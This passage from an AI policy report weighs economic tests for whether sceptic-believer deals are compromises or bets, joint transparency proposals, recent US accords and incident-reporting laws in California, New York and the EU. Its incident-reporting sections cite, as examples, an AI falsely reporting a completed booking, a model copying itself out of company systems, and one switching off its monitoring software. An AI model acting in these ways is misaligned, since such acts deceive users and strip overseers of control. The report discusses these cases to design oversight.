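Even a shared belief can mislead an official who hears only the conclusion. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each privately draw a ball from an urn that holds a few white balls and many black ones. An observer asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even, and both say odd. Both must have drawn white, because someone who had drawn black would have expected the other ball to be black too and said even. The observer should therefore conclude that the total is two, which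 is even. If the two had heard each other's answers, they would have changed their minds. A minister who gets the same advice separately from a sceptic and a believer should have them compare their reasons before relying on the advice.

### No-betting dominance

Suppose the lobbyist and the campaigner's bill has these invented effects, compared with leaving the law alone.

| | If AI stays normal | If superintelligence arrives |
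|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | +5 | −100 |
| Believer | −5 | +40 |

If p is the probability that superintelligence arrives while the law is in force, the sceptic's expected gain is 5(1 − p) − 100p, and the believer's is −5(1 − p) + 40p. The sceptic puts p at 0.1% and expects to gain about 4.9. The believer puts it at 25% and expects to gain 6.25, so both sign. But the sceptic's expected gain is positive only if p is below 5/105, or about 4.8%, and the believer's only if p is above 5/45, or about 11%, so no single forecast makes the deal good for both.

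Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) propose a test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that excludes deals that depend on disagreement. Everyone affected by a deal must prefer it, and there must be at least one forecast they could all share and still prefer it. Suppose Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill puts the chance at one third, and they each bet a dollar on it. No shared forecast would let both expect to gain, so the bet fails the test. Now suppose Agnes gives her start-up idea a 90% chance of success but won't risk $1 million on it, while Barry puts the chance at only 30% but is willing to invest the money for half the profit. Their deal passes because both would still want it if they agreed on 90%.

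The bill passes this test if the sceptic's loss under superintelligence falls from 100 to 20. The sceptic then gains whenever p is below 20%, so both sides gain from the deal at any shared forecast between about 11% and 20%. With the other numbers unchanged, the deal stops being a bet once the sceptic's loss is below 40, the size of the believer's gain.

Neither party has to hold the forecast that supports the deal. Gilboa and colleagues allow a forecast outside the range of the parties' views, because if at least one party is wrong, all of them may be. An official therefore needs to know how each future would affect the parties, but not what they believe. This helps when lobbyists have reasons to misstate their forecasts.

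One can also spot a bet without using probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a shared supporting forecast exists exactly when every weighted average of the parties' results is a gain in at least one future. If the sceptic has a weight of 40% and the believer 60%, their average result under the original bill is −1 if AI stays normal and −16 if superintelligence arrives. Someone with those chances of turning out to be the sceptic or the believer would therefore lose either way. When the sceptic's loss is only 20, no choice of weights produces a loss in both futures.

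Supporters of a bet can get it through the test by adding a future in which the deal makes everybody much better off, then choosing a forecast that gives this future enough weight. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this problem and illustrate it with a future of "eternal bliss". In debates about AI, a benevolent superintelligence that cured every disease could serve the same purpose. The parties therefore have to agree which futures count before they apply the test, as they do with minimax regret.

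### Gains under everyone's forecast

A stricter test requires everyone to gain under every party's actual forecast. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, present it as a standard of good faith. If a party trusts its own forecast, and that forecast implies that its partner will lose, it should warn the partner instead of signing.

Agnes and Barry meet this standard. Agnes risks no money, and Barry expects to gain if the chance of success is above about 18%, and both forecasts are higher than that. Ada, another entrepreneur, would have to work 16 hours a day for three years. Ada thinks the company has a 90% chance of success, and the investor thinks 30%. Both would want the deal if the chance were 90%, so it isn't a bet. But the investor thinks 30% is too low to justify so much work, and expects to profit from Ada's mistake.

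The bill fails this test even with the sceptic's loss under superintelligence reduced to 20. At the believer's forecast of 25%, the sceptic expects to lose 1.25, and at the sceptic's forecast of 0.1%, the believer expects to lose almost 5. The bill would pass only if the sceptic's loss under superintelligence fell below 15 and the believer's loss in the normal future fell from 5 to about 0.04. When forecasts are this far apart, the believer can accept almost no loss in the normal future, so the test is nearly as demanding as dominance.

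Legislators can also create a bet in stages. Gayer and colleagues show that two deals can each pass the no-betting test but fail it when combined. Suppose the lobbyist and the campaigner split their bill in two. An emergency bill creates the severe controls and funds research useful to everyone. A deregulation bill loosens today's rules and funds preparations for superintelligence.

| | Sceptic, normal | Sceptic, superintelligence | Believer, normal | Believer, superintelligence |
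|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency bill | +1 | −100 | +1 | +20 |
| Deregulation bill | +4 | 0 | −6 | +20 |
| Both bills | +5 | −100 | −5 | +40 |

Each party supports both bills given its own forecast. Both parties would also support the emergency bill if they shared any forecast below about 1%, and the deregulation bill if they shared any forecast above about 23% but short of certainty. Together the two bills have the same effects as the original one, which the parties would not both support under any shared forecast. Gayer and colleagues prove that a series of deals cannot add up to a pure bet if each deal passes the test and only redistributes a fixed total. But regulation also creates and destroys value, so a legislature should test the whole package.

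### The belief-neutral criterion

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) begins with an argument between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about the filling of a pillow. Joe was 90% sure that it was natural, and Bob was 90% sure that it was artificial. They agreed that the loser would pay the winner $100. To find out who was right, they had to cut the pillow open, and the winner would spend $50 on a new one. Each therefore expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100, or $35. But together they would be $50 poorer, whoever won.

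Under the belief-neutral criterion, one option is worse than another if it yields lower total welfare under every reasonable forecast. Reasonable forecasts normally include the parties' own forecasts and every mixture of them. A planner can therefore reject the pillow bet without knowing what the pillow contains. The no-betting test does not rank the bet above leaving the pillow alone, but it also cannot rank leaving the pillow alone above the bet, because both men prefer to bet.

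When the sceptic's and the believer's gains count equally, the original bill has a combined effect of 0 if AI stays normal and −60 if superintelligence arrives, so it is worse than no deal at every forecast from 0.1% to 25%. If the sceptic's loss is 20 instead, the combined effects are 0 and +20, and the deal is better than no deal at each of those forecasts.

| Test | Sceptic's loss is 100 | Sceptic's loss is 20 |
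|---|---|---|
| No-betting dominance | Fails | Passes |
| Gains under everyone's forecast | Fails | Fails |
| Belief-neutral criterion, counting both parties equally | Worse than no deal | Better than no deal |

The lobbyist may not accept that a gain to the campaigner makes up for a loss to the companies. Brunnermeier and colleagues also offer a version that doesn't require fixed weights for the parties' welfare, but it only sorts options into efficient, inefficient and unclassified, and doesn't compare two options directly. Both versions assume that the planner knows some people's beliefs are distorted. Disagreement about superintelligence alone may not show that, since careful people can start from different assumptions.

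The criterion can't rank a policy when people disagree about whether it creates or destroys value overall. Suppose Bob thinks the pillow is probably poisonous, so that removing it would protect the public. The bet then raises total welfare by Bob's forecast and lowers it by Joe's. Disputes over pausing AI development are often similar, because a sceptic expects a pause to delay useful products for no benefit, while a believer expects it to prevent a disaster. Brunnermeier and colleagues recommend leaving the market alone in such cases, but a believer could reply that this is one of the options in dispute.

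### Lighter rules now, severe rules later

Whether the bill is a compromise or a bet depends largely on how much the sceptic would lose under the severe rules if superintelligence did arrive. A sceptical lobbyist who thinks the rules would be reasonable in that case risks only a modest loss and can defend the bill to someone with a different forecast, but one who signs only because they expect the rules never to apply is betting. A negotiator can tell which it is by asking both parties what they would lose under the deal if the other were right.

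This kind of bet is also hard to enforce. As superintelligence approached, companies facing a loss of 100 would have a strong reason to push for repeal, and the campaigner would already have given up today's protections. If repeal would leave the campaigner with neither a gain nor a loss under superintelligence, a campaigner who puts the chance of superintelligence at 25% should sign only if the severe rules have more than a 37.5% chance of surviving.

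There are two ways to turn the bet into a compromise. One is to bring the sceptic's loss below 40, perhaps by confining the severe rules to the most dangerous systems or compensating companies that have to stop work. The other is to reduce what the believer gives up now, perhaps by keeping the existing rules against fraud and unsafe products. If that cut the believer's loss in the normal future from 5 to below 2, some shared forecast would support the deal even with the sceptic's loss at 100.

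### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing why

If policymakers accepted only agreements based on shared reasons, they would have to reject much of ordinary politics. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an agreement "incompletely theorized" when people agree on a measure without agreeing on why it is right. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known example.

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed this approach for AI policy, where people working on AI's present harms often seemed divided from those working on its longer-term dangers. They thought it suited disputes that were unlikely to be resolved soon, but where people urgently needed to act together. They cite the natural and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. By keeping to common policy goals, this group helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile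 Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost influence as a result. These cases are some evidence that a united group has more influence, but they don't show that what it agrees on is right.

An incompletely theorized agreement need not be spurious, because reasons can differ without contradicting each other. A sceptic might want AI companies to protect their models from theft because criminals could use stolen models for fraud. A believer might want the same protection because a stolen model could help a reckless government build superintelligence. Both reasons could be right, and the sceptic's would still hold if the believer's forecast came true. The lobbyist's and the campaigner's reasons do conflict, because each depends on the other's forecast being wrong.

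Leaving the reasons open tends to cause trouble later, when somebody has to interpret the measure. Suppose a law requires strong security for "dangerous models", and an inspector has to decide whether it covers a model that a company uses only for its own research. The believer will say yes, because automated research is the most likely route to superintelligence. The sceptic may say no, because the public never uses the model. The inspector can't appeal to a shared purpose, because the parties never agreed on one. The same dispute will recur when the agency decides which companies to inspect first and when the legislature sets the agency's budget.

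An ambiguous text can even be a compromise under one reading and a bet under another. The sceptic might lose 20 if the severe rules in the lobbyist and the campaigner's bill apply only to systems with a specified dangerous ability, but 100 if an agency can extend them to every large model. The parties don't have to agree on their reasons, but they should agree on how the text applies to the cases they can foresee, say who decides the rest, and test the deal under the broadest reading a court might accept.

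### Whether risk probabilities can justify coercion

Sometimes the two sides don't agree on a policy, and one wants the state to act on a forecast the other rejects. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also wrote the normal technology essay, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on estimates of the risk of human extinction. They say a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who impose such limits must be able to explain the probability behind their decision, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they can't do this for extinction from AI.

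Forecasters can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. They can also derive one from a reliable model, as astronomers do for large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but AI policy has no such model. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

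A good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary scoring can barely detect exaggerated estimates of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident which is better. They still recommend policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates" that help even if the risk is negligible, which is close to the standard used in this report.

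Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that opponents of restriction also rely on forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. Calling a risk negligible is also a forecast, but a vaguer one. Hickman adds that numbers let people see how the same event would change different minds. Someone who had put the chance of extinction at one in a million might raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, while someone at 10% who had expected such an attack might move only to 10.2%.

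Hickman also cites the Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. This shows the value of forecasting wars, which have many precedents, but it doesn't answer the objection that extinction by AI has none. The point about inaction is stronger, because a government that leaves AI alone is relying on a forecast whether it expects little harm from AI or expects restrictions to backfire.

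Narayanan and Kapoor could defend inaction without a forecast by arguing that the state must justify limits on freedom, while developers need not justify their work. But that presumption is weaker when one person's freedom endangers others. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest judging such harm by the beliefs of the person who causes it. By that standard, a developer who thinks a new system has a 10% chance of killing everyone could hardly oppose restrictions on the grounds that the risk is speculative. A developer who sincerely thinks the chance is zero could still make that objection, so the standard would reward developers for not looking into the risk.

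The amount of evidence a government needs may also depend on what the rule does. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. Weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is also a reason to make developers register their largest systems and document the risks, because otherwise the evidence may never appear. The paper compares the absence of observed disasters with the nine successful launches before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded. If a registration rule covers too many companies, the main drawback is unnecessary paperwork, which the paper considers negligible beside the possible harms.

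Companies might object that registration is a first step towards heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that any later rules would come from people acting on what they had learned, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information. But a sceptic and a believer may both support registration only because each expects the findings to help their side, the sceptic in arguing against further rules and the believer in arguing for them. Their agreement is sounder if both say beforehand which findings would change their minds, and both would rather know the answer even if it went against them.

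## What sceptics and believers have jointly endorsed

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan et al., 2025) lists eleven points of agreement between Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who all worked on *AI 2027*. Five of the points are mostly forecasts and six mostly concern policy. Asterisk magazine published the list on its blog.

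The article grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Kapoor, Larsen and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher at Anthropic, helped look for questions about the next few years on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised that nobody found any. Carlini brought the group together and wrote a first draft, which the others reworked until it represented their views. None of them belongs to the mirage camp, and nobody appointed them to speak for the other two camps.

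### The shared forecasts

Both sides expect AI to remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, although *AI 2027* suggests the change might begin somewhat earlier. Until then, when AI takes over one part of a job, the parts it can't do will limit the overall pace. Both also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it came into use within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect strong AGI that soon, because they think it can't be built in a laboratory and would need slow feedback from the real world. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought strong AGI more likely than not within ten years, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively.

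Both sides thought AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet neither would have been very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. It might get lost on the airline's website and then falsely report that it had made the booking. The *AI 2027* side expected developers to fix such flaws within about ten years, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

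They also agreed that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025. People would still do most of the work, and AI would not be able to "independently discover new science".

### The policy points

Some of the six policy points contain several measures, which differ in how much they would tell a legislator to do.

| Measure | How specific it is | Do both sides have the same reason? |
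|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Regular, both during training and at the end | Yes |
| Safety disclosures by developers | Detailed reports on why they think their systems are safe | Yes |
| No autonomous AI control of critical systems | Examples include nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions | Yes, for current AI |
| Whistleblower protection and safe harbours | Names the tools but not their terms | Yes |
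| Alignment research | Names fields of research but no funding | No |
| Government expertise | General | Yes |
| Wider use of AI in the economy | General | Largely |
| Watching for secret rapid progress | General | No |

A safe harbour is a promise that outside researchers who test a system in good faith will not face lawsuits or lose their accounts. Alignment means training AI to behave in line with people's values and expectations.

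Even the most specific measures leave much for a legislature to settle. None of them names an agency, penalty or deadline. One calls for "frontier" developers to disclose their safety measures but doesn't define which companies those are. A law would need a cut-off, such as a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model, and the two sides have not agreed on one.

Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment research is useful but expect other ways of controlling AI to help manage its effects. *AI 2027* accepts this for weaker systems but expects those other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which would make alignment essential. The agreement is real despite these different reasons, since a sceptic who came to expect strong AGI would want more alignment research, and a believer who stopped expecting it would still see some use for the research.

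Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with the *AI 2027* side that it would be dangerous for a company to make very rapid AI progress without anyone outside knowing, so both want governments to look out for it. They agree on this despite different expectations about the feedback loop in AI research. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side predicts that the loop will start within two to ten years and that the results will overturn sceptics' arguments about what it cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data to hold it back.

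Their agreement on critical systems may not last. *AI 2027* holds that it might eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI that has proved sufficiently aligned or controllable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a job for people. Both sides could support a ban that covers today's systems, but a permanent ban would go further than the Asterisk article does.

Most of the measures help people find out what AI companies are doing, through audits, disclosures, whistleblowers, outside researchers and expert officials. Of the four instruments this report examines, only incident reporting appears, in a call for the public to learn of safety incidents quickly. Liability, licensing and capability thresholds are missing without explanation, as are limits on who may obtain dangerous capabilities. One likely reason is that sceptics expect licensing to delay useful products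 without any benefit, while disclosure can help either side, including by proving it right.

### What the results in mathematics change

The forecast about new science held for about a year, until the results on the Riemann hypothesis and the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The forecast about strong AGI may no longer be shared, because Lifland and Kokotajlo have since moved to earlier dates.

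Two of the policy points relied on AI remaining a tool for some years. The first was that AI's spread through the economy is generally welcome. Both sides hoped that wider use would bring immediate benefits, teach people about AI's risks and help defenders prepare for attacks. A believer who now expects strong AGI in 2027 has less reason to want companies to depend on AI before anyone can align it. The second point was that people can keep AI under control without solving alignment. The *AI 2027* side trusted such controls only for weaker systems, so this part of the agreement shrinks as AI improves.

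The ban on autonomous control still makes sense if AI becomes much more capable, because it rests on the concern that AI may be unreliable or misaligned. A system that can settle a famous conjecture may still lie about a flight booking. But the ban will become harder to defend as AI improves, because a ministry that keeps people in charge of every important decision will be giving up greater benefits.

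The case for transparency, auditing and government expertise does not depend on forecasts of strong AGI. The Asterisk article treats openness as valuable even if strong AGI never comes. Faster progress mainly affects the timing of these measures. Officials would learn little from an annual audit of a company that trained several new models a year, but the audits described in the article would still work because they take place during training. Watching for secret progress has become more urgent for believers, and sceptics who were wrong about new science also have some reason to care more about it.

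### Other joint proposals

Kokotajlo had already written one joint proposal, with Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. The two had disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large AI models that the governor vetoed in September 2024. A few weeks later, in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they proposed four measures that could be either laws or voluntary commitments:

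- An AI company would tell the public when it first saw a major new capability in one of its systems, but not how it had achieved it. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- Companies would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
- Companies would publish their safety cases, which explain why a model will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe. They could remove trade secrets, and no regulator would have to approve the documents.
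- Employees who reported legal violations or extreme risks would have legal protection, based on the final version of SB 1047.

The first measure is a mild capability-triggered rule, because the duty begins only when a specified ability appears. This goes a step further than the 2025 article, although each company's own safety plan would set out which abilities count. The later article adds outside auditors, safe harbours and government expertise.

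Ball and Kokotajlo's agreement is weaker evidence that a measure makes sense under opposed forecasts. They disagreed about a bill, but both described themselves as deeply uncertain about where AI was heading. Kokotajlo also helped write both lists, so the overlap between the lists does not reflect independent views. Still, transparency had support from well beyond this pair. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* counted them in a growing coalition that also included Yoshua Bengio, and noted that Ball had since moved to the White House.

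The Federation of American Scientists drew up a list of measures that it thinks several camps could support, including the "mirage" camp, which sees AI as mostly hype. The measures include better testing, more openness about what models can do and where companies use them, and more government staff who understand AI. Testing should continue after release and reflect the setting in which people use a system. Officials should be able to judge the claims of critics as well as those of developers. The mirage camp has an interest in these measures because good tests would expose products that don't work.

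The think tank warns that the camps still "do not imply identical policies". It also recommends model security and access controls, but does not list them among the measures it expects several camps to support. That list is the think tank's own judgement after its workshops, and no camp has formally signed it.

Several joint statements followed in 2026, but none was an agreement between people who had stated opposing forecasts. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but not to slow anything yet. Some signatories gave quite different reasons. Shengjia Zhao wrote that AI companies were very close to systems that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, while Laura Weidinger argued that a technology as transformational as electricity required deliberate choices about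 how to introduce it. But all the signatories worked for frontier AI companies, and the statement starts from the possibility that AI research will soon be automated.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, has a wider range of supporters. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the campaign group Pause AI. A union might sign because it fears for its members' jobs, and Pause AI because it fears human extinction. Those reasons are compatible, but a legislator can't work out from such a broad principle which systems to regulate. In September, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, business rivals who both take superintelligence seriously, agreed that AI development needed to slow down.

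### Whether the federal government has acted

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, mainly to argue against restricting the release of AI models. They observed that even the measures both sides wanted, such as transparency, auditing and safe harbours, had led to no concrete federal action. They blamed decades of accumulating procedures and veto points, which make it hard for Congress and the agencies to do ordinary work together. Presidents can act alone, so people who want action on AI turn to them instead.

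Congress has taken one step towards building government expertise on AI. A December 2025 law, summarised in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), set up a Defense Department committee to assess AI's likely course and its risks. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

Most developments since May have come from the White House. In June President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government access to advanced models a month before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). The administration kept its framework for these reviews confidential, so the public could not see how officials judged the models. In September a coalition of advocates asked the administration to publish the framework (ARI,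 *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord's title refers to "super intelligence", but *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that this is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. A company could sign without accepting any forecast of superintelligence. In October the administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

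The accord gained deadlines in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also promised minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying these controls should stop models from getting into "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

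Kapoor and Narayanan's observation is therefore out of date on auditing, though the change is modest. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The existing deadlines do not cover safe harbours or whistleblowers. Congress has not passed a law on the subject either. By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee, including one that would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The accord also fits Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation, since the president reached it without Congress.

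### Whether agreement produces only weak measures

A believer may object that lists like these leave out whatever would prevent a catastrophe. Each side can remove anything it dislikes, and the remaining measures tend to be those that constrain companies least. If an auditor found that a new model tries to copy itself to outside computers, the measures in the Asterisk article would let the auditor report the problem and let an employee speak up safely, but the company could continue training. The reporting and security baseline in the earlier loss table has the same weakness, since it is better than doing nothing but leaves most of the damage from superintelligence.

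In June 2026, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

Supporters of the modest measures reply that stronger ones depend on them. An agency can't sensibly license a model if nobody on its staff can assess a safety case, and a court will struggle to decide whether a developer was careless if it has no records of what the developer knew. Ball and Kokotajlo argued that a public kept uninformed might back clueless laws, or no laws when some were needed. Anthropic has also argued that transparency could give policymakers the evidence to decide whether further regulation is warranted. The company has a commercial interest in starting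 with lighter rules, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

Bills now before Congress give the reply some support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would each let the government block dangerous models. Two of them, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations to check the models. Auditors who gain experience under the voluntary accord could later check models under a law that attached consequences to their findings.

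The bills also suggest that agreement, at least between parties, does not always produce weak policy. MONITOR would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, and it is the only one with backers from both parties, though only one backer is a Republican. Its supporters may still share a forecast about AI despite belonging to different parties.

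The reply is less convincing to someone who thinks time is short. Modest measures help prevent a catastrophe only if a government can act on what it learns before the catastrophe happens. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt development almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the Act in January 2027, those provisions would start in July 2028. Some of the *AI 2027* group think AI is more likely than not to have surpassed top human experts before then.

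## Incident reporting and transparency duties

Incident reporting is the only one of the four instruments that Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* side jointly endorsed. It works only if someone notices an event, decides that it counts and reports it in time, and someone else works out why it happened and responds.

Incident reporting gives people who doubt that superintelligence is achievable a record of ordinary failures, such as a hospital tool that misses sick patients or an AI agent that deletes a customer's files. Buyers and regulators can use this record to find out which products work. People who think superintelligence is achievable also get early signs of loss of control, such as a model that switches off the software monitoring it. Neither group's reason for supporting reporting depends on the other's forecast being wrong, so they can genuinely agree on the policy.

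Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned a study of AI policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. In the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely severe harm is, but their case for incident reporting doesn't depend on who is right. They argue that even perfectly designed safety rules would let some serious harm through, so governments need a way to learn about it. Bengio and Narayanan both reviewed a draft, though that doesn't mean they endorsed it.

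### How a report reaches someone who can act

A reporting system must first define what counts as an incident, which is hard to do for AI. Mengesha points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency gives nuclear regulators a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, so they can quickly understand one another's reports. AI failures often fit no clear category. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but then fails to improve itself. Few people would want to leave that incident out of the record, even if it hurt nobody.

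The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI models, defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses tend to be more common than disasters, so they offer more chances to learn. But after a near miss, a company can more easily persuade itself that there is nothing to report.

The developer is often the only party able to detect an incident, because it holds the records of what its models did. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that the European Commission wants companies to collect these records continuously, because the evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company notices an incident. Companies that sign the code also agree to look for incidents in police reports, the news, social media and research papers, and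 to help users and other businesses report problems. Detection can still fail if employees see something odd and don't realise that it matters.

A short deadline lets the authority warn others while the danger lasts, but the company may not yet know what happened. The code therefore lets companies report in stages. The first report covers basic facts such as the harm, the events that led to it and the model involved, and the company can state what it doesn't yet know. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that.

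A company that analyzes its own incident may be tempted to blame a contractor or a one-off mistake. An authority with reports from several companies can look for patterns that no single company could see, such as the same escape route in two companies' test environments. To do this, it needs staff who understand the reports.

Finally, reports are useful only if someone acts on them, perhaps by warning other developers, ordering a fix or opening an investigation. Bommasani and colleagues think existing regulators could often deal with the risks that reports uncover, without new powers specific to AI. Where they can't, the reports would show which powers are missing.

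### The rules in California, New York and the EU

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and amendments to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets a start date of 1 January 2027. Both laws cover developers whose models exceed a compute threshold.

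The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports. Companies can follow the code or show another way that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | EU (AI Act and code) |
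|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Same as California | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
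| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Reports go to officials; the code doesn't require companies to publish them |
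| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Companies that follow the code have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's can start sooner, once the developer has enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. That makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by putting off a conclusion.

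The American definition is narrow. A "catastrophic risk" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. In smaller incidents, loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception counts only if a model uses it to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

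Under this definition, sceptics would learn nothing about a faulty hospital tool that harmed 20 patients, and believers would miss most early signs of loss of control, which tend to come before anyone gets hurt. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which counts the theft of a model even if the theft only damages property. California could extend that wording to company reports.

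The EU's definition is broader and covers ordinary failures, including serious harm to one person's health. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that companies have criticised its terms as vague. Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gives companies definitions and examples. People who doubt that superintelligence is achievable have more to gain from the Article 73 duty than from rules limited to the most powerful models.

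Both states also require disclosure before anything goes wrong. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework describing how they test for dangerous abilities, protect their models and respond to incidents, and they can be fined for not following it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. If they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally, they must regularly send the state a summary, by default every three months. For people who believe superintelligence is achievable, these internal-use summaries may be more useful than the incident reports, because they cover systems the public never sees and don't depend on anyone getting hurt.

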